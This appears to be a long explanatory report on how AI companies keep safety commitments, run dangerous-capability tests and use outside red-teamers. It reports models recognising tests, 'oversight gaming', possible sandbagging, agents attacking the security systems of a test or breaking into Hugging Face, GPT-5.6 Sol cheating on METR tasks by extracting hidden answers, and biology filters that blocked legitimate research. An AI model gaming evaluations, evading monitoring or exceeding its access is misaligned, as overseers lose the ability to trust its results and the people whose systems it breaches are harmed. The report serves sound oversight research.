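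The low score for third-party reporting is partly due to the scoring method. The White House text let companies either set up a new reward scheme or add AI to an existing one, but the researchers scored each option as a separate point. Google kept its promise by taking the second option, but got only half marks. If either option earned full marks, the average would be 50 per cent instead of 34. Eight companies would still score zero, and their silence here is fairly good evidence that they had no substantial scheme, because a reward for reporting faults works only if outsiders know about it.

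With only eight commitments, these explanations are hard to separate. Watermarking was visible, had a technical standard and didn't apply to half the companies, so the scores can't show which of these mattered most.

### Weight security and the problem of silence

Weight security had the lowest score, although it fits companies' existing aims better than most safety practices do. The White House text refers to weights as "core intellectual property". Most of these companies either neglected one of their most valuable assets or protected it and said little about doing so.

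The detailed scores suggest that some of these companies were protecting their model weights. IBM and Nvidia sell such security services to clients, but neither clearly said it used them for its own models. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, but didn't mention weights. Google earned a point for a general document about access to its production systems, which looks like similar evidence.

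The commitment also mattered less for some companies than for others. Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI publish the weights of some of their main models, so a thief has less to gain, at least after release. Scale AI mostly provides services to other developers. A score of zero for one of these companies is much less worrying than a zero for a company whose closed model could help with a cyberattack.

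Companies also have a legitimate reason to disclose little about security, since details of their defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points. Anthropic, for example, had published its plan for two-party controls, which stop any one person from reaching the weights alone, and had mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI and Microsoft had described their access controls. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

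That would show that a programme exists, but not that it works. Outside auditors could look at the details in confidence and publish only a verdict, much as they do for factories certified to ISO 14001. Without something like this, the public record on weight security will probably remain poor even if the security itself is good.

On other commitments too, companies can miss points for work they did but didn't fully disclose. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no red-teaming points, because it didn't show that they covered the required risks. Apple described red-teaming its models and also earned no points for it.

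The researchers acknowledge that companies promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. They defend scoring disclosures by arguing that the companies made their pledges with great publicity and have said they support transparency. This defence is stronger for red-teaming than they suggest, because that commitment also includes a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures", so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing still broke part of it. The defence is weakest for weight security, because that commitment covers protecting the weights and doesn't mention publication.

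### Good scores for weak conduct

A company can also score well for a practice it carries out badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, drew on outside critics and news reports, which the scoring excluded. It reported that OpenAI's bug bounty program did not cover problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for the same commitment, saying the program did cover them. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement, so a later improvement doesn't explain the disagreement.

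Transformer also repeated a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model than o1, into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." None of this could affect OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming, because the researchers excluded news reports and scored o1. A single whistleblower's account isn't conclusive, but OpenAI's own reports are unlikely to reveal that testing before a launch went badly.

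Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the same outlet that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the rewards offered by Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitments were worded loosely enough that a company could keep its promise while adopting the practice only symbolically.

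MIT Technology Review used a different method in 2024. It asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and reporting. The two assessments broadly agree, although both rely on companies' descriptions of themselves.

Neither can show whether the commitments changed anything. Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and colleagues had no outside companies to compare with the signatories, and they scored the signatories only once. They also counted anything a company had done since the start of 2023, months before the first signing, so some of OpenAI's 25 points may be for things it would have done anyway.

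### What has changed since 2024

These scores describe companies at the end of 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the exercise. The closest later measure is an annual index that asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what AI developers disclose, from the data they train on to how people use their models. It covers far more than safety, and two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments also work on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 41 out of 100 for thirteen companies, compared with averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

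The fall since 2024 is probably smaller than it looks. The 2025 edition used new questions and added companies, including xAI, which scored just 14. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for the information on six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so some of the decline may come from companies that didn't take part.

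Even so, some scores fell sharply. Mistral dropped 37 points and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Meta was not one of the six companies the researchers had to look up. New questions may account for a few points, but they seem unlikely to explain why Meta lost about half its score. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a different outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

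The index also suggests that business customers may reward disclosure. IBM, which scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments, scored 95 on the index, the highest in its history. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models, such as data and computing power. Business customers may ask more questions than consumers do, which would fit the finding from China that certified companies complied more fully when customers checked. But four companies are too few to establish this.

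The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index had done well on the White House commitments, but all finished in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking may lead the worst performers to improve but have little effect on the rest.

A company can also stop disclosing something with almost no consequences. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company wants to be "extremely transparent". She proposes that AI companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a number they already have. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers in the index, published that figure in 2024 but had stopped by 2025.

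## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish the results of safety tests. The most demanding of those tests are dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers usually report these evaluations in a system card, also called a model card, which accompanies a new model and can be more than 200 pages long.

### One evaluation, from threat to release

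In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 blocks less and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair covers several risks, including the risk that the model could help someone develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon.

Testing starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. In Anthropic's, the threat is a well-funded team that lacks one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic considers their scarcity the main barrier to new weapons, so it set the capability threshold at the point where a model could replace the specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it.

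Nobody can safely test from end to end whether a model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, so Anthropic tested parts of the process. Testers generally used an earlier version of the model that hadn't been trained to refuse, because the normal model refuses many of the tasks. Experts in biology and chemical defence planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third chemist gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

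In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included a plant-disease specialist, but graders could not reliably tell which ones. The best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Anthropic also used tests that a computer can mark. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied RNA sequences, each scored by an undisclosed laboratory measurement. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. The model predicted scores better than the person at the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat all 57.

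Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It regards success on the RNA task as necessary for designing new weapons but far from sufficient, and it gave more weight to the experts' observations. They noticed that the model rarely produced original ideas and kept returning to the same design. Its plans were over-optimistic until someone challenged them, and it sometimes misreported the findings of published papers. The team in the threat model lacks the expertise to catch such errors.

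The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on the impressions of a few people. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses were worse in the version they tested than in the one it released, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The crop exercise is evidence against the conclusion, since non-specialists with the model nearly matched specialists. No particular score would have settled the matter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's similar verdict on the next model but asked what higher number would have changed it.

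Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5, although it judged that neither model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards restrict some legitimate research because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

### Who publishes tests, and why testing spread

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence up to early June. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broad set of tests and used outside testers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, and the institute urged Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai to publish full ones. Without a framework, a developer has no stated threshold to compare its test results with.

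Anthropic and OpenAI both test for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The institute found no data from xAI on the automation of AI research. It also told OpenAI to test a model for the risks of internal use before staff use it widely. OpenAI has since done this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass tests of its behaviour before most staff could use it as a coding agent.

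Published results are also hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a test from Dyno in which the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble properly. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 measured examples to learn from, while Anthropic gave its model none from the test data, and the two companies scored the answers differently. Their system cards therefore don't show which model is better at the task.

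Despite these gaps, testing spread quickly among the large developers. In a February review of its own framework, Anthropic (2026) recalled that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one in 2023. Several of Rogers's attributes help to explain this. Testing is easy to try, because a company can test one model and see what it learns before promising anything about the next. It is also highly compatible with developers' existing work, since they constantly measure their models on mathematics and programming, and a virology quiz needs much the same software and staff. Developers can also buy questions they could not write themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a virology test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

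A system card also lets outsiders see that a company tests for dangerous capabilities, and a high score in it advertises the model. A drug company may well want to buy access after reading that Mythos 5.1 outperformed most human candidates at predicting how RNA behaves.

These advantages apply mainly to quick, cheap tests. A trial in a real laboratory, where people attempt procedures with and without a model's help, takes far longer and requires skills that AI companies mostly lack. It would provide better evidence about the danger but is much harder to repeat at every launch.

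### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for staff and outside groups from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, because automation can speed up existing tests but can't do much to speed up the search for dangers nobody has thought of.

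More recently, OpenAI has shown that it will take longer after an alarming result. It warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the highest cyber threshold, and released the model almost four weeks later. This doesn't show how long OpenAI tests a model when the results aren't alarming.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, although people were already using it in the Gemini app. When the six-page card appeared, outside experts complained that it did not mention Google's safety framework. Google published the results of its dangerous capability tests later. That November, it published a card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro at about the time of the launch.

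OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. A month later, OpenAI published some of the model's safety scores on a public web page, but these covered areas such as refusals and jailbreaks, not help with weapons. xAI released Grok 4 that July, weeks before publishing a card. OpenAI now covers some additional models in appendices, as it did for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the Astra card.

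Google and OpenAI each defended a missing report by saying that the practice didn't cover the model. If a company can decide at each launch what counts as "experimental" or "frontier", its promise to report constrains it very little. Still, outsiders noticed the missing documents within days, and both companies later published more. The *Financial Times* needed insiders to reveal the shortened tests, and outsiders have had no comparable way to check whether OpenAI restored the lost testing time.

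In the 2024 entry of its policy log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a smaller lapse. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may be right, but the extension also relaxed the rule the company had just broken.

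### When a good score says little

A longer timetable helps only if the tests can still distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. By February 2026 Anthropic doubted that its biology tests could do this, and described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic didn't have a strong case that the risk was high either. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Later in the year the company published system cards for three new models in about ten weeks.

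A test can become much less informative as models improve. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous, and that 95 per cent of dangerous models would pass its test but only 10 per cent of harmless ones would. If the model passes, the company should raise its estimate to about 70 per cent, and if it fails, lower it to about 1 per cent. Now suppose that general progress means 90 per cent of harmless models also pass. A pass should then raise the estimate only from 20 to about 21 per cent.

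OpenAI ran into the same problem when it used four tests to judge whether Astra could help novices make known biological weapons. It compared Astra's scores with those of human experts. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated what it would have scored if every refusal had counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
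| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra exceeded two of the thresholds on its unadjusted score and three when refusals counted as correct. The result on the third test depends on that adjustment, so when a company succeeds in training a model to refuse, the model's underlying ability becomes harder to measure. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having crossed the overall threshold, but said that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests because they may no longer distinguish between strong models.

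OpenAI has already retired two older biology tests for a higher threshold, which concerns help with designing new threats, and introduced three that use unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below the cutoff on all three. OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Replacing worn-out tests doesn't amount to abandoning a safety practice, provided that the new tests measure the danger at least as well.

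Anthropic has moved further from scored tests when assessing whether its models can automate AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mostly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it leaves out of the public version of its risk report. Anthropic had already conceded in February that ruling out that a model had reached this capability threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". At that time it had promised a separate sabotage risk report for each clearly stronger model. Under the framework it adopted later that month, it instead publishes a risk report on all its models every three to six months and updates the assessment in each new model's system card. These written judgments may be more informative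 than a saturated test, but outsiders will find it harder to notice if the standard slips.

This loss of information threatens lasting adoption more than a late document does. A manager who wants to drop an expensive test can truthfully say its result no longer affects the decision. Uninformative results also weaken the case for companies and governments to act together. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to strengthen their safeguards, but concluded that its own uncertainty made that argument weak.

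### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI looks for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It calls reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". A model can do this and still complete the task honestly. OpenAI uses a separate term, "oversight gaming", for when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. It added examples of both to the Astra card a week after publication.

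Sometimes a test leaks information that makes it easier to pass. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was always exactly one, because a label in the testing software included the phrase "single_true". With that information, a model can score 20 per cent by guessing, against a threshold of 30 per cent.

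A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the results most when the tests measure behaviour. OpenAI placed models in a simulated hacking exercise where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier model tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. The difference may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise the test. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of failures does not show that the model is reliable and should be weighed against the evidence on test recognition.

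A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so a high score on a capability test is still evidence of ability. But a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags in ordinary tests. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1.

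Neither company can fully rule it out, because both rely partly on what a model writes in its reasoning. Astra controls that text better than its predecessor did, and Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models Anthropic has tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Low scores therefore deserve the least trust, though a company would use them to justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards, which cost less.

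### Results that changed a release

A company can run all these tests and then launch as planned. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to whether a model crosses a threshold. At other companies, there are documented cases of test results changing what the company did.

OpenAI's tests of Astra are the clearest example. The company's highest cyber threshold covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of these skills, but in one task it recalled a different flaw from the one it was asked about, so OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the material in training. The company built a new test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra did well on that too. Experts then set it to attack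 a widely used web browser without hints. Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12 hours.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the highest level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had confirmed the finding and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI gave no original launch date in either announcement, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

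OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, because of an accident rather than a test score. During an earlier cyber evaluation, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accident shows that testing becomes more dangerous, and more expensive to do safely, as models improve.

At Anthropic, test results have affected safeguards more than they have affected release dates. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic described the burden on its operations as reasonable. It went further in June 2026 with Mythos 5, the first model for which it found the novel-weapons threshold a close call. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment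 than for previous models" and applied the expanded biology safeguards anyway. Only weeks earlier, it had reworded the threshold, saying the change was meant to track the threat better.

Those safeguards also hindered users with legitimate questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the requests it now lets through are harmless, the safeguard is about as strong as before and much easier to keep, but outsiders must rely mostly on the company's word that they are. Anthropic still kept the expanded safeguards for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records that it extended them to that model three weeks later, although it judged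 that neither model had crossed the threshold.

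## Red-teaming and outside evaluators

Red-teamers look for faults that predefined tests miss, such as a way to persuade a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Their work overlaps with dangerous-capability evaluation, because outsiders invited to attack a model often measure its abilities too. Companies care a great deal about who does the testing, because an outsider may want to make public an embarrassing fault that an employee would report to a manager.

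### Who tests, and on whose terms

These are the usual terms for each form of testing, although contracts vary.

| Who or what tests | Who chooses the scope | Who sees the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The company | The company | The company |
| Automated attacks | The company | The company | The company |
| Contracted experts | Mostly the company | The company and the expert | The company, or the expert with its approval |
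| Bug bounty hunters | The company, through the scheme's rules | The company and the finder | Often the finder, if the company agrees |
| Government institutes | The institute, within the access it gets | The institute and the company | Either, usually after the company has checked for secrets |
| Independent groups with early access | The group and the company together | The group and the company | The group, after the company's review |
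| Researchers using the public product | The researcher | The researcher, until they report it | The researcher, at some legal risk |

Automated attacks test a model the way a staff team does, but on a much larger scale. One model writes thousands of prompts, a second checks whether the answers break the rules, and the software keeps varying the prompts that succeeded. A company can repeat this cheaply before every launch, but the software mostly finds the kinds of faults its designers built it to find.

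Contracted experts bring knowledge that the company lacks. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then rate how much it could help a novice. But OpenAI chose the question and reported the exercise in its system card. OpenAI doesn't call this red-teaming, because the specialists were not attacking the model's safeguards. Google DeepMind let outside groups choose their own methods for testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google did not name the groups, and its own staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports.

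A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a fault that fits the company's rules. Critics of the White House commitments pointed out that some large companies' schemes excluded jailbreaks. Outsiders who find a fault that no scheme covers have less reason to report it. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report what they find, or tell only one developer about a fault that affects several.

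Outside researchers may also be afraid to test AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes terms of service that prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to study it risks a ban or even a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning protection for people who test in good faith. Many companies already give this kind of protection to researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software.

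### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, test models for governments. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations are legitimate because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. But before a launch, an institute can test only what the company gives it. Anthropic, for example, gave UK AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let outside evaluators publish after a review in which Anthropic could remove material.

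US CAISI and UK AISI both tested whether GPT-5 could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and tried to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's agreements with them are voluntary. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools that OpenAI does not release to the public.

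Government testing can be even less visible to the public than a company's own. In September 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US government was using a secret security framework to judge which frontier models companies could release. The campaign group Protect Democracy had sued to see the framework and received 132 pages, which Marcus described as "very partly" revealing.

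### Independent groups

The best-known independent evaluators are METR, which studies how well models work on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception. Companies often give both groups access to a model before release, under a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators. Under these terms, anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator must get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay every outside assessor, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

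METR described how these terms worked in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR (2026) therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Such a contract can work well if the evaluator is honest and the company behaves well, but readers have to trust both of them.

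Companies have sometimes accepted terms that give outside evaluators more independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a broader study of risk and let it publish without their approval. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a Google pilot in which the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test.

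Time is another constraint. Outside groups had continuous access to GPT-5 for at most between two and three weeks before its release, and OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely before the outside tests finished. Google allowed up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that limits on access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous.

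In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside the companies, with access closer to an employee's. That March, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

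In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord. Apollo is to have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

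These terms are stronger than those of a contract that requires written approval for everything. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Why companies mostly test themselves

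Companies' own staff still do most of the testing described in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classed 68 per cent as internal. A small set of groups that worked for several developers did the rest, and developers funded some of the groups that evaluated them. The count includes all kinds of evaluation, not only red-teaming, and covers only what companies chose to report.

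Internal red-teaming started with an advantage because it came from computer security. Software companies had long employed people to attack their own systems, so AI developers could adopt the name and many of the methods, and hire some of the staff. In Rogers's terms, the practice was highly compatible with how they already worked. A company could also try it on a small scale, with a few employees working for an afternoon.

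Red-teaming also finds faults that matter commercially. A company loses business if its chatbot insults customers or leaks their data, even if the chatbot poses no catastrophic risk. Most preventive innovations have no visible result, but a red-teamer can show a manager a fault and, within days, the repair. The same team can then spend some of its time on rarer and more serious dangers, work that would be harder to justify as a separate expense.

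The third advantage is control. The company decides what its staff attack, when they stop and who hears about the results. It can overrule its staff and launch anyway, and outsiders may never know. Using an outside evaluator takes away some of that control and has other drawbacks. Charnock and Williams's group lists the risk to trade secrets, the staff time required, and the possibility that a court will later demand documents the company has shared.

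Developers have kept this control in their written policies too. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it in its own "when available and feasible". Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". Some of this wording is sensible, since few groups can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but it also lets a company skip outside testing without breaking its promise.

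*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that independent evaluators often find things that internal teams miss when they focus on known threats. Outside evaluators also have no bonus that depends on a launch. The case for admitting them is therefore strongest for faults that a company is least likely to look for or want to find.

Many companies publish no results from either internal or outside safety tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* covers an index of 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks for users. Developers published no third-party test data for 23 of the agents and no internal safety results for 25. Internal red-teaming may well be common at these companies, but outsiders can't tell.

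### What companies did with 179 findings

The best evidence on whether companies act on outsiders' findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published on 18 November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

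Most of the findings gave companies nothing to fix. The researchers classed a finding as adverse only if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Using the frameworks was a good choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that the industry's own policies recognise. The researchers counted 211 adverse findings, 179 of which also met their preset criteria for significant risk.

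They then looked for each company's response. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding, so a real repair that the company never linked to the report would not count.

For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86.0 per cent, the researchers found no response that qualified. The other 25 had one.

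Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers found documentation that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. When a company ignores an evaluator's report, the evaluator can therefore rarely expect a regulator to step in.

In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who exploited both flaws and also tricked the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and publicly credited CAISI. Conditions were close to ideal for a quick response because the flaws were specific, engineers knew how to repair them, and leaving them open would have harmed paying customers.

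When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden shortcuts, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The results were almost useless because they depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model had even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

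METR's report recorded no fix, though METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had found and shared similar incidents itself. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR later found that one of the main reasons was to understand how the test was scored. Charnock and Williams's group trace the tendency to chase scores back to o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, and conclude that OpenAI had not fully fixed it in later models. OpenAI had only weeks to act on METR's June report, so the break-in doesn't prove that it ignored the warning. Retraining a model not to chase scores is also much harder than patching a security flaw.

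### Repairs that nobody announces

The main objection to the Belfer Center's figure is that companies may fix faults without announcing it or crediting the finder. They often have good reasons. Describing a repaired jailbreak can help attackers find a similar one, and admitting a fault can invite a lawsuit. Staff may have found the same problem first, leaving nobody outside to credit. A company may also address a dozen outside findings with one broad safeguard, such as the biology filters Anthropic introduced in 2025, without naming any of the findings.

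If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the true share with a response would be 57 per cent instead of 14. To bring the share above half, they would need to have fixed at least 65, or about four in ten. That is quite possible for jailbreaks, which companies patch all the time. It seems less likely for deeper problems such as cheating, because outsiders who test the next model often find the same behaviour.

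A company that fixes a serious fault because of an outsider's report has good reason to publicise it, especially once the repair is complete and the details are no longer dangerous. Companies already advertise outside testing in their system cards, and OpenAI says it aims to be transparent about how outside input shapes its safety process. Researchers could find only 25 reports of such fixes, which should lower our estimate of how often companies respond, though not all the way to 14 per cent.

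Other features of the study could make companies look less responsive than they are. It starts from published reports, so it misses problems that evaluators reported privately and companies fixed before anyone wrote about them. Government institutes probably do much of their most useful work this way. Many academics test models without any arrangement with the developer, which may never hear about the result. For findings from August 2026, companies had less than four months to document a response before the study appeared.

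Errors can also run in the other direction, because a documented mitigation may not work and a company can credit an evaluator while making only a small change. Judging whether a response is proportionate also takes discretion. Casper co-authored both papers led by Charnock, which argue for giving evaluators more access, so readers may reasonably want to see how someone with different views would code the same cases.

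The study found that, for most of the serious hazards that outsiders documented, the public has no way to check whether the company did anything in response. It therefore can't give the share of faults that companies fixed. It also can't show that invited evaluators have less influence than a company's own red team, because nobody has comparable records of what staff found and what managers did about it.

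### Letting evaluators in and acting on what they find

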